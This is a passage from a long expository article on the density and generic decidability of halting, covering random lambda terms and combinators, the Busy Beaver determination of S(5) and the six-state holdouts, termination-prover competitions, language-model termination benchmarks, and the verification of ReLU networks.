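| $\lambda x.x$ | 1 | 2 |
| $\lambda x.\lambda y.x$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\Omega$ | 5 | 9 |
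| 100 lambdas, then the variable of the last | 100 | 101 |
| 100 lambdas, then the variable of the first | 100 | 200 |

Terms with many variables far from their lambdas are now large, so they no longer make up most of the terms of any given size. In *Statistical properties of lambda terms*, Bendkowski, Bodini and Dovgal (2018) calculate that the average index in a large random term is about 0.42 and that a closed term begins with about 1.4 lambdas on average. Because variables are usually close to their lambdas, small closed parts are common. Any fixed term, including $\Omega$, occurs in almost every large term, so almost no large term is strongly normalizing.

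This proof also covers terms with free variables (those not bound by any lambda), but the result still holds if we count only closed terms, which have none. *Combinatorics of λ-terms* (Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues, 2016) finds that closed terms make up about 12.8% of all large terms, so a set that is negligible among all terms is also negligible among closed ones.

Convergence to the limit is again slow. In the 2015 paper, the share of terms without $\Omega$ is multiplied by about 0.9999874 for each added unit of size, so 88% of terms of size 10,000 still lack it. The paper also counts the small closed terms that have a simple type, a consistent description of the arguments and results of every function in the term. All such terms are strongly normalizing, and they make up 57% of closed terms of size 10 and 23% of those of size 24.

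Strong normalization is thus generically decidable under both measures, but for opposite and equally uninformative reasons. If variables have size zero, an algorithm can answer "yes" whenever a term has a safe shape. If a variable's size grows with the distance to its binder, an algorithm can answer "no" whenever a term contains $\Omega$. Each test decides almost every term under its own measure and almost none under the other.

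Neither measure matches the space a term takes up in memory. If variables add nothing to a term's size, there are more than $2^{7800}$ closed terms of size 1,000, so most of them need nearly 7,800 bits or more to write down. With de Bruijn indices, about 1,740 bits are enough for any term of that size. However, a variable that refers to one of 100 lambdas can then add as much as 100 to the size, which is excessive because seven bits can record the choice. Bendkowski (2020), in *How to generate random lambda terms?*, considers neither representation better than the other and mentions a logarithmic size for variables as another possibility.

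Programmers who use typed languages may care more about typed terms than about either population. Bendkowski reports in the same survey that if variables add nothing to a term's size, fewer than one in 100,000 closed terms of size 50 has a simple type. The *order* of a typed term measures how deeply it nests functions that take functions as arguments. The survey also describes a result by Asada and others that almost all typed terms of order $k$ have a run whose length is a $(k-1)$-fold exponential, which for order three means an exponential of an exponential. It is easy to prove that these runs end, but they may be too long to wait for.

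### Whether some order of steps ends

A program can contain an infinite loop and still halt if the loop never runs. Real implementations follow a fixed order of steps, so weak normalization is closer to what programmers mean by halting. By the standardization theorem, if any order of steps ends, then so does always reducing the leftmost, outermost part that can be reduced. A combinator that contains $SII(SII)$ may still be weakly normalizing, because this order may discard the loop before reaching it.

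In *On the likelihood of normalisation in combinatory logic*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and Zaionc (2016) show that among combinators built from $K$ and $S$ alone, neither the halting nor the non-halting ones are a negligible share. Combinators of the form $KSM$ or $KKM$ become $S$ or $K$ after one step, whatever $M$ is. The number of combinators grows about eightfold with each application, and $M$ has two applications fewer than the whole, so each form makes up about $1/64$ of all large combinators. At least $1/32$ of large combinators therefore halt. A loop at the far left of a combinator can't be discarded, so the whole combinator never halts. Counting combinators of this kind shows that at least one in 262,144 never halts.

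To raise the lower bound, Bendkowski and colleagues use a grammar for each $m$ that generates exactly the combinators that halt in $m$ steps, then calculate what share of large combinators these make up. The share is 9.0% for one step, 6.4% for two, and down to 2.8% for seven. Adding these shares proves that at least 34% of large combinators halt. The grammars grow so quickly with $m$ that the calculation soon requires too much computation to continue.

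They also ran 1,200 random combinators, each with 50 million applications, on a supercomputer for up to 1,000 steps. All but 176 halted, taking about 32 steps on average. This suggests that about 85% of combinators halt, though chance could move that figure by about two percentage points in a sample this size. Some of the 176 might have halted if run for longer.

No one knows whether the shares for one step, two steps and so on add up to the full halting share. Their sum can't exceed the full halting share, but it could be smaller if a fixed share of combinators halts only after a number of steps that grows with their size. The experiments suggest that the average number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the size, so a shortfall is possible.

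The cloning argument shows that weak normalization, unlike strong normalization, has no generic solution here. This derivation is not taken from the literature. For any combinators $M$ and $X$, $KMX$ reduces to $M in one step, so it halts exactly when $M$ does. If $M$ has $k$ applications, these clones of $M$ make up about $8^{-(k+2)}$ of all large combinators. This share doesn't shrink as the size grows, so no partial decider can answer on a generic set.

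The argument also works for lambda terms with de Bruijn indices. If $M$ is closed, the term $(\lambda x.M)\,N$ reduces to $M$ whatever $N$ is, and such terms again make up a fixed share of all terms as size grows. Under this measure, no partial decider for weak normalization answers on a generic set. If variables have size zero, some partial decider does, because terms that pass the shape test terminate under every reduction order, and weak normalization requires only one. The size measure thus determines both which answer is typical and whether the problem is generically decidable. As with normalized Turing machines, the hard instances in this argument are mostly padding.

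### What remains open

David and colleagues asked which size measures make almost all terms strongly normalizing, which make almost none strongly normalizing, and whether any give a share in between. The results for de Bruijn indices partly answer this question. If a variable's size grows logarithmically with its index, the same counting argument shows that almost no term is strongly normalizing when free variables are allowed. But closed terms then appear to be a vanishing share of all terms, so the result does not necessarily apply to them.

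Research since 2018 has mostly counted terms in restricted families. *The asymptotic number of BCK(p)-terms* (2026) studies closed terms in which each lambda binds at most $p$ variable occurrences. When $p = 1$, every term halts, because no step can copy anything. The paper also counts the family for $p = 2$, which includes $\Omega$, a term that never halts. *Asymptotics of linear normal lambda terms* (2026) counts terms that have no steps left to take and in which each lambda binds exactly one variable occurrence. As of December 2026, no later work appears to have improved the 34% bound for combinators or determined what share of them halt.

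## Small Turing machines checked one by one: the Busy Beaver project

The results so far describe what happens as programs grow without limit, and they tell us little about programs of any particular size. For very small Turing machines, people can try to determine whether each one halts. In 2024 an online collaboration finished this task for all machines with five states and two symbols, started on a blank two-way tape. The collaborators wanted to find a single number, but their records also show how many machines each method settled and what the hardest ones were like.

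### The Busy Beaver function

Some machines with $n$ states halt on a blank tape and the others run forever. The *Busy Beaver value* $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any halting one takes. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no algorithm can compute. Anyone who knew $S(n)$ could decide whether a given $n$-state machine halts by running it for $S(n)$ steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. The function $BB(k)$ can be used in the same way for programs written as bit strings.

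Finding $S(n)$ also requires deciding every $n$-state machine. A machine that halts after $k$ steps shows that $S(n)$ is at least $k$. To show that $S(n)$ is no larger, one must prove that every machine still running after $k$ steps runs forever. A partial decider that settles 99.999% of the machines isn't enough, since any of the others might halt after more than $k$ steps.

For a fixed $n$ there are only finitely many machines, so a correct table of answers exists. Undecidability means that no single method works for all $n$, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding the table for a particular $n$. The first four values are $S(1) = 1$, $S(2) = 6$, $S(3) = 21$ and $S(4) = 107$. Allen Brady, who published the proof for four states in 1983, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

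The candidate for five states was a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, and this is its whole program:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, go to B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, go to D |
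| E | halt | write 0, left, go to A |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that $S(5) = 47{,}176{,}870$, the largest number of steps a five-state machine can take from a blank tape before halting. The work began in 2022, when Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge.org. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation. In 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, released a complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof). Coq checks all the machines itself in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on the project, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, and the translation was complete by the end of that month.

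### Listing behaviours instead of tables

Each of the ten instructions in a five-state table is either undefined, which means the machine halts there, or one of $2 \times 2 \times 5 = 20$ combinations of symbol, direction and next state. That gives $21^{10}$ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The proof examines only 181,385,789 machines because it uses *tree normal form*, an enumeration that Brady invented in the 1960s.

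The enumeration starts with an empty table and runs it. Whenever a machine reaches an instruction missing from its table, the enumeration creates a new machine for each way of filling in that one entry, and runs those. New states are named in the order the machine first enters them, so renamed copies never appear. The first move is always to the right, which excludes mirror images. If a machine runs forever, its empty entries stay empty, because it will never use them. Machines with no empty entries can't halt, so the enumeration leaves them out.

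### What each method settled

The collaborators ran a series of partial deciders, each of which always stops and outputs "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The table groups the methods, some of which they ran several times with different settings.

| Method | Never halt | Halt | Left to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 | 6,011,979 |
| Windows on the tape | 6,005,142 | 0 | 6,837 |
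| Repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 | 260 |
| Finite automata, plain and weighted | 40 | 0 | 220 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 | 37 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 | 24 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Loop detection alone settles 96.7% of the list, nearly all of it within the first 130 steps of each run. All but 12,459 of the machines that halt also do so within 130 steps. Running every machine for that long and guessing that those still running never halt would therefore give the wrong answer for one machine in 14,600. This strategy is almost always right for five-state machines, but in any optimal language it errs on a positive share of programs.

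### How the loop detector works

Some machines loop because their whole configuration recurs. Others repeat a pattern of behaviour while moving along the tape, without ever repeating a configuration. About 86% of the loops the detector found were of the second kind.

The detector records the state, the symbol read and the head position at every step. It then looks for a block of state-symbol pairs that occurs twice consecutively. This repetition alone doesn't prove that the machine runs forever, since a machine moving along a row of 1s also repeats itself until it reaches the end of the row. The detector therefore also uses the head positions.

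Suppose the head starts both rounds at the same cell. The machine carries out the same instructions in both, so it visits the same cells and leaves the same symbols on them. The third round therefore starts with the same state and the same symbols as the second, so it and every later round must go the same way.

The head may also start each round further to the right than it has ever been. For example, one machine writes a 1 and moves right, writes a 1 and moves left, and then moves right twice over those 1s, using the states A, B, C and D in turn before it returns to A. It visits cells 0, 1, 0, 1 in the first round and 2, 3, 2, 3 in the second. Both rounds begin with every cell to the right of the starting cell blank. From the second round on, any cell the machine reads to the left of the starting cell is one that it wrote in the round before, at the same distance from the start. The third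 round therefore has to match the second again, and the machine runs forever. The same argument applies when the head travels left.

### How the window method works

Many machines never settle into a loop. For example, a machine that counts upwards in binary keeps producing new tape contents. The window method tracks only a few cells on either side of the head to prove that such a machine never halts. With a window of three cells on each side, it works as follows.

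1. Start with the blank window: three 0s, the head in state A reading a 0, and three more 0s.
2. Apply the machine's instruction. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a head in state B that reads a 0, with 011 on its left and 100 on its right. If the instruction is to write a 1, move right and enter state C, the head now reads a 1, with 111 on its left.
3. Only two cells, 00, are still known on the right, because the third was outside the old window. Look up every three-symbol string beginning with 00 that the method has recorded on the right of the head, and add one new window for each.
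4. Record the old left-hand string, 011, for use when the head comes back. Moves to the left work in the same way with the sides exchanged.
5. Repeat this for all windows, including old ones when new strings turn up. If some window leads to an undefined instruction, output "unknown". If no new windows appear, output "never halts".

For a five-state machine there are at most $5 \times 2^7 = 640$ windows of this size, so the procedure always ends. The windows it collects include every one the head can encounter in the real run, and usually some that never occur, because step 3 joins strings from different moments. If no collected window leads to a halt, the machine can't halt. If one does, it may be a window that never occurs, so the method leaves the question undecided.

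The plain version settled 5.1 million machines. Another 887,093 needed a refinement in which each cell also stores the last few state-symbol pairs with which the head visited it. The methods that use repeated blocks and finite automata also look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and that no step can leave, but they describe the set without a window. For the last forty machines of this type, the Coq proof includes a description of the set for each machine and only checks it, instead of searching for the set.

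### The thirteen individual proofs

Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, wrote a program in 2003 that left 43 five-state machines unsettled. Twenty years later, there were thirteen machines that no decider could settle. Each was either one of those 43 or one he had marked as easy to prove by hand.

One of them, Skelet #1, is a travelling loop. It starts to repeat only after about $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps, and each round then takes more than eight billion steps. No step-by-step simulation could have reached the loop. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop with a simulator that proves general rules about the machine's behaviour and uses them to skip ahead.

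The last machine to be settled was Skelet #17. Its tape holds a list of whole numbers, each written as that many copies of 10 and separated by single 1s, so 10101110 stands for the list 2, 0, 1. The machine transforms the list by rules related to Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. It halts only if the first two numbers are zero and all the others are even. Chris Xu proved in a separate paper that this never happens, and mxdys gave a different proof in almost 7,000 lines of Coq. Nothing in the machine's ten-entry table suggests that it would need so much more work than the machines listed near it.

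### Which population the percentages describe

The 96.7% refers to a list in which each behaviour appears roughly once, so complicated machines get far more weight than they would in a count of tables. Four of the 21 possible first instructions keep the machine in state A and send it along the blank tape forever. Tables that start with one of these instructions make up 19% of all tables, more than three trillion, but only two entries in the list. A machine that visits all five states and uses nine of its ten instructions corresponds to only 1,008 tables, because there are 24 ways to name the states, two choices of direction and 21 ways to fill the unused entry. Unlike the population of normalized machines, the list contains no padded clones.

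The format of the tables also affects how many machines are easy to decide. Here only one of the 21 choices for each entry halts, so a share of $(20/21)^{10}$, or 61%, of all five-state tables contain no halting instruction and obviously never halt. With more states, this share approaches $e^{-1/2}$, which is still about 61%. Hamkins and Miasnikov count four versions of each halting instruction, one for every combination of symbol and direction, although all four halt the machine. In their count, the same test therefore settles only 13.5% of large programs.

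Loop detection and windows settle all but two of the 858,909 four-state machines in the corresponding list. They leave 6,837 five-state machines unsettled, a share about sixteen times as large but still tiny. Two sizes aren't enough to tell how this share changes with more states, so the project leaves the question about large machines on a two-way tape open.

### Six states

The list for six states contains about 33 billion machines. The project calls the unsettled ones *holdouts*. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 1,303 holdouts as of 30 October 2026, or about one machine in 25 million. The number is 608 if machines known to have the same outcome are counted as one.

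The halting machines have become much harder to follow. The current record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than

$$10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 8$$

steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers: $10 \uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $10^{10^{10}}$, and $10 \uparrow\uparrow 8$ is a tower of eight tens. That number is the height of another tower, whose value is the height of the last one. Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, recalls that the record in 2022 was a tower of only fifteen tens. Writing such a number out in ordinary notation is physically impossible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). With five states, the collaborators could simulate every halting machine to the end. With six, a machine that halts may need a mathematical proof that it does.

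### Antihydra

In June 2024 the collaborators identified a six-state machine, now called Antihydra, whose halting depends on a simple question about a sequence of whole numbers. The sequence starts at 8, and each number $x$ is followed by $3x/2$ if it is even and $(3x-1)/2$ if it is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. Antihydra halts if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even numbers, and otherwise it runs forever.

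*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rules that connect the machine to this sequence. The tape holds two rows of 1s. One row's length is the balance, and the other's is always four less than the current number. A formula gives the exact number of steps the machine takes for each update of the sequence.

Antihydra almost certainly never halts. If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the balance would rise by half a point per number on average. Let $p$ be the chance that it ever falls below its present level. An odd number brings it down at once, while an even number raises it by two, so that it must then fall three times. Hence

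$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p^3, \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618,$$

and a machine with balance $B$ halts with probability $p^{B+1}$. In the part of the sequence that people have computed, the balance has passed one billion, which leaves a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody knows how to prove that it keeps behaving as if it were. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule of halving even numbers and replacing an odd $x$ with $3x+1$. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a poor probabilistic model can predict certain halting for a machine that provably never halts.

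The project calls machines of this kind *Cryptids*, and its wiki lists about twenty with six states. Roughly half of them should halt by the same sort of reasoning, and one could either halt or run forever. Since $S(6)$ depends on all of them, Blanchard and colleagues, alluding to Brady, predict that nobody will ever prove its value.

Unlike the hard instances that cloning produces, Cryptids contain no padding. A six-state table has only twelve instructions, which fit into 56 bits. So hard mathematical problems appear in programs far too short for anyone to have hidden them there on purpose. People who deliberately encode known problems have needed larger machines. One with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and one with 748 halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, they can't prove that the second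 machine runs forever, so they can't prove the value of $S(748)$ either.

### Settling holdouts with AI

The list of six-state holdouts shrank by 327 in the first eight months of 2026 and by 391 in the next two, according to the dated lists on BusyBeaverWiki. The wiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September attributes much of the faster progress to AI solvers. Many of the machines that mxdys settled that month were counters of one type, 31 of which behaved alike. For machines with two states and five symbols, contributors used OpenAI's GPT-6 and the AI prover Aristotle to produce Lean proofs for 22 holdouts. By 3 November, mxdys had confirmed all 22 results in Coq (now Rocq), leaving 37 holdouts.

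Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used AI to find out what a holdout computes, which doesn't necessarily settle whether it halts. Their system simulates a machine and compresses its tape into repeated blocks. Google's Gemini then proposes rules for how the lengths of the blocks change, tests them against further simulation and drafts a proof, which an AI agent turns into a formal proof in Lean. For each of eleven six-state holdouts that nobody had analysed before, the system proved that the machine halts if and only if a certain Collatz-like sequence reaches a halting condition. Nobody yet knows whether any of these sequences does, and the researchers provisionally count all eleven as new Cryptids.

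## Programs written for use: termination provers and language models

Most software is written to do a job, such as sorting a list or working out today's date, unlike the Turing machines on the Busy Beaver lists. Counting all possible programs equally would not represent this software, because programmers keep writing the same few kinds of loop and never write most of what a language permits. There is also no natural sequence of program sizes along which the share of programs decided could approach a limit. Researchers can only collect examples and see how often an automatic *termination prover* settles them. Such a tool is meant to be a partial decider. It tries to prove that a program ends on every input, or that it runs forever on some input, and gives no answer if both attempts fail.

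### Proving that a loop ends

The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a quantity that goes down in every round and can't go down forever. Researchers now call this quantity a *ranking function*. In a loop over whole numbers, it must be at least 0 before each round and fall by at least 1 during the round. Turing recommended this method in a 1949 talk on checking programs. He wanted the programmer to supply the quantity and someone else to check it.

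If a loop adds 2 to $x$ and subtracts 1 from $y$ as long as $x < y$, the gap $y - x$ is a ranking function, because it is positive whenever the loop continues and falls by 3 each round. If $x$ starts at 0 and $y$ at 10, the gap takes the values 10, 7, 4, 1 and −2, and the loop stops after four rounds.

A prover can find this function by solving inequalities. It tries the form $f = ax + by + c$ with unknown coefficients. One round changes $f$ by $2a - b$, so the coefficients must satisfy $2a - b \leq -1$, and $f$ must be at least 0 whenever $x < y$. The values $a = -1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$ satisfy both conditions. If no function of this form exists, the loop may still end for a more complicated reason.

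Some loops need two quantities. Suppose a loop runs as long as $x$ and $y$ are both positive, and in each round the user picks one of two actions:

- subtract 1 from $x$ and set $y$ to any whole number;
- subtract 1 from $y$ and leave $x$ alone.

From $x = 2$, $y = 1$, the user can move to $x = 1$, $y = 1{,}000$ and then subtract from $y$ a thousand times before the loop stops. The user could equally have chosen a million. A single whole-number ranking function would need a starting value larger than every possible number of remaining rounds. No whole number is that large, so no such function exists.

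The pair $(x, y)$ works if we compare pairs as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry, then by the second if the first entries are equal. Each round either lowers $x$ or keeps $x$ the same and lowers $y$. Since $x$ can decrease only finitely many times, and $y$ can decrease only finitely many times while $x$ stays the same, the loop ends whatever the user does. Researchers call this a *lexicographic* ranking function. Nested loops often have one, with the outer loop's counter as the first entry and the inner loop's as the second.

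### Proving that a loop never ends

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds 2 to $x$ as long as $x$ is even. If $x$ starts even, it stays even, so the loop never ends. The even numbers form a *recurrent set*, a set of states that the program can enter and never has to leave. To prove non-termination, a prover must show that the program can reach the set, that the loop doesn't stop in any of its states, and that from each of them at least one possible step keeps the program in the set. The window method for Turing machines relies on a similar set.

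A recurrent set may contain only one state. On 31 December 2008, many of Microsoft's Zune music players froze because of a loop that converted a count of days since 1980 into a year. As long as more than 365 days remained, the loop was supposed to subtract the length of a year and move on to the next. But in a leap year, it subtracted 366 days only if more than 366 remained. On the last day of 2008 exactly 366 remained, so the loop changed nothing and repeated forever. A prover that tried the number of remaining days as a ranking function would have found the one case in which it doesn't go down.

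### What the provers settle

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests such tools every year on C programs. In 2026, its main termination category had 2,146 tasks, 1,346 with programs that end on every input and 800 with programs that don't. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. The table shows the three best tools. The totals come from *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), and the split between the first two columns follows from the points that SV-COMP (2026) lists for each group of tasks.

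| Tool | Right that the program ends | Right that it may not end, confirmed | Right that it may not end, unconfirmed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,268 | 512 | 162 | 1 |
| UAutomizer | 963 | 595 | 5 | 0 |
| AProVE | 970 | 41 | 42 | 0 |

PROTON solved 83% of the tasks by the competition's rules, and 90% if the unconfirmed answers count. Therefore, no more than 204 tasks (9.5%) were left that no tool solved. PROTON made one error, reporting that a program runs forever when it actually ends.

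Under the rules, a tool that answers "may run forever" must supply a *witness*, a description of the infinite run that a separate program can check. A tool that answers "ends" scores without a proof, because the format for termination proofs is still being tested. The organisers can mark an answer without a proof because they already know the right one, but a user with a new program can't check it that way. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON falls back on "high-confidence termination checks" when it finds no infinite run. Its lead in the first column may partly come from answering without a proof.

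Some other tools made serious errors. Graves-CPA, which its developers no longer maintain, scored −115 points on 34 programs with bit-level arithmetic. The largest penalty for a wrong answer is 32 points, so it must have given at least four.

### Why these shares are not densities

Beyer and Strejček explain that anyone can contribute tasks to the public collection. Each task comes with its expected answer, so programs that nobody has been able to judge can't count. During a training phase, developers see their tools' results and repair the tools before the final run. Non-terminating programs make up 37% of the tasks because contributors include them on purpose. About a quarter of the 2025 termination tasks belonged to product lines, which are families of programs that differ only in which features are switched on. Such variants can give one underlying problem a large weight, as clones of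 a Turing machine can.

A different selection of tasks can reverse the ranking. SV-COMP separately scores two groups of termination tasks from larger software. On 215 tasks from Linux device drivers, UAutomizer earned 201 of 257 possible points and PROTON only 37. On 32 tasks from uthash, a library for storing data in C programs, PROTON earned 54 of 64 points and UAutomizer none.

The older Termination Competition has the same limitation. According to Termination Portal's *Termination Competition*, its problems come from a database that also accepts submissions from people who don't take part. Frohn (2026), in *termCOMP ’26*, reports that AProVE, together with the tools KoAT and LoAT, won the C category in July 2026 by 12 points and found the category's only new proof. In a category for string rewriting, where the question is whether one can keep replacing pieces of text forever, the tool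 MnM found 131 new proofs, all for problems that one person had submitted the year before. In a related category, Jörg Endrullis contributed 16 problems meant to run forever without repeating a simple loop, and the tools left 11 unsolved. A single contributor can considerably raise or lower the share of solved problems.

Frohn also records wrong answers. AProVE produced a faulty termination proof for one of Endrullis's problems. In a category for programs over whole numbers, the tools VeryMax and KoAT gave contradictory answers, and the organisers could not resolve the conflict.

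### Asking language models

Sultan and colleagues gave five language models the 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025. For each C program, a model had to answer "ends on all inputs", "can run forever" or "unknown". A correct "ends" earned 2 points, and a correct "can run forever" earned 1 point if the model also supplied a valid witness. A wrong "can run forever" lost 16 points, and a wrong "ends" lost 32.

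The researchers collected 20 answers per task and scored the models in two ways. One used a single answer picked at random. The other used ten answers and counted any disagreement among them as "don't know".

| Model | Single answer | Ten answers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

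The maximum was 4,079 points. PROTON earned 3,685 in the actual competition and UAutomizer 3,334, so with agreement the two best models would have come second and third. The models used much more expensive hardware than the provers, and both date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Requiring a model's ten answers to agree helps the weaker models most, because it turns many of their wrong guesses into harmless abstentions. Qwen's answers conflicted on 23% of tasks and GPT-5's on only 3%. But a model can make the same mistake ten times, so requiring agreement doesn't make it a partial decider.

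The researchers sorted the tasks by length into three groups of equal size, and the models scored lower on the longer programs. The terminating programs that GPT-5 judged correctly averaged 4,422 tokens (word fragments), while the non-terminating ones it wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,492. Length may not be the cause, since long programs also differ in kind from short ones. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on 15% of programs that run several threads at once.

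The tasks and their answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues consider memorisation an unlikely explanation. In a related test, renaming functions and variables made no difference, and models often gave the right answer but failed to produce a valid witness.

### A prediction and a proof

*CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced one of these models, explains that running a program isn't enough to tell whether it always halts, because nobody can observe in finite time that a run never ends, and trying every input isn't feasible. It therefore asks models to name an input on which the program runs forever. This is more specific than a yes or no, but someone still has to prove that the program never halts on that input.

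In the study by Sultan and colleagues, each witness is a graph of steps through the program that leads into a cycle, and UAutomizer checks whether the program can really follow it forever. GPT-5 was almost always right about which programs can run forever, but only 41% of its correct verdicts came with a witness that passed. None of the failures were formatting errors. The programs with valid witnesses were again shorter, averaging 4,874 tokens against 10,356 for those without. The 41% may be an underestimate, because the researchers used only one checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it.

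They also tried a simpler format, in which the model states the exact condition on the inputs under which the program runs forever, such as "$x$ is negative and $y$ is zero". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the condition right on 87% of first attempts, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 programs that involve products and squares, it scored 77%. An automatic solver checked each condition against one that a person had worked out beforehand. Because the check needs a known answer, it can measure the model's understanding but can't certify a program whose behaviour nobody knows yet.

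As with any algorithm that may err, a user can't tell from a verdict alone whether it is correct. AI systems can also produce full proofs, as they did for some of the Busy Beaver holdouts in 2026. A proof checker can then verify the result without relying on the system that found it.

### Programs written with a reason in mind

A likely explanation for provers' success on an undecidable problem is that people who write a loop usually have a reason to believe it will end. The reason has to be simple enough to keep in mind while programming, and it often amounts to a ranking function, such as the length of a shrinking list or the distance between a counter and its limit. The prover then only has to rediscover the programmer's argument. The competition results fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the organisers admit only programs that somebody already knows to halt or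 not to halt.

The explanation implies that even a short program can be hard if nobody has such a reason. An example is the loop that applies the Collatz rule, halving an even $x$ and replacing an odd one with $3x + 1$, until $x$ reaches 1. Starting from 27, $x$ climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. If the loop ends for every positive integer, then the number of remaining steps is a ranking function. But using it requires first proving that this number is always finite, which is the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians have searched for decades without finding a more useful function.

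If we replace $3x + 1$ with $x + 1$, the loop becomes easy. Any odd $x$ above 1 is then followed by $x + 1$ and next by $(x+1)/2$, which is smaller than $x$. The two programs are almost equally long and differ only in the factor 3, but we can prove with a simple argument that the second one stops. People write the original loop to investigate whether it ends, much as they write programs to search for a counterexample to a conjecture. They can have a purpose for such programs without believing that they will stop.

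A programmer's reason for expecting a program to halt can also be wrong, as it was for the Zune. It still helps to find the error, because it identifies which quantity a prover should examine.

Code written by AI is a different test, since it may have no author who had a reason to expect it to halt. Language models learn largely from human code, so they probably reproduce many loops that people wrote with a ranking function in mind, and those should be just as easy to prove terminating. This is a conjecture, and SV-COMP scores can't settle it because the tasks are grouped mainly by program features, not by whether AI wrote the code. The conjecture seems weakest for programs that an AI system finds by trial and error and keeps because they pass their tests, since tests can miss an infinite loop. The Zune loop, for example, would have passed a test on any date except the last day of a leap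 year.

Developers could ask the AI system for a ranking function along with the code. Sultan and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models generate such functions. A conventional prover can check whether the function's value decreases in every round and never falls below zero. If the function is wrong, the check fails and the developer gets no certificate, which is safer than getting a verdict that nobody can check.

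## Neural networks with random weights

A neural network is also a program, but nobody writes most of it. An engineer chooses an architecture and sets its weights to random numbers, which training then adjusts until the network performs its task. Neural networks therefore have a reference distribution that people sample from in practice, unlike Turing machines or lambda terms. An untrained network computes nothing useful, but mathematicians can prove much more about it than about a trained one.

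### The network and its random start

The simplest kind is the *feedforward ReLU network*. It passes a list of numbers $x$ through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the list by a matrix of *weights* and then replaces every negative entry with zero. This second operation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, is short for "rectified linear unit". With $L$ hidden layers, the network computes

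$$f(x) = W_{L+1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_L \cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)\cdots).$$

Each entry of a hidden layer is a *neuron*, and the number of neurons in a layer is its *width*. *Random initialisation* draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. For a layer with $n$ inputs, a common choice of variance is $2/n$, which keeps the entries at about the same size from layer to layer.

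### Checking a network exactly

Data pass through such a network only once, so it always halts. Even questions about infinitely many inputs are decidable, such as whether the output can exceed 10 when all inputs lie between 0 and 1. A neuron is on if it passes its number along and off if it outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function, and we can settle the question for that pattern with linear programming (a standard method for optimising linear functions under linear constraints). We can settle it for the whole network by checking every pattern, but 100 hidden neurons have up to $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

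Better methods skip most of the patterns, but the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A short construction shows why, provided neurons can also add a constant to their input, as they usually can. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is the standard NP-complete problem. For a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the expression $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$ is zero if $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ is zero exactly when at least one of them is 1. A network can add up the first expression for each variable and the second for each clause, replacing $x$ with $1 - x$ wherever a clause contains "not $x$". Its output can reach zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

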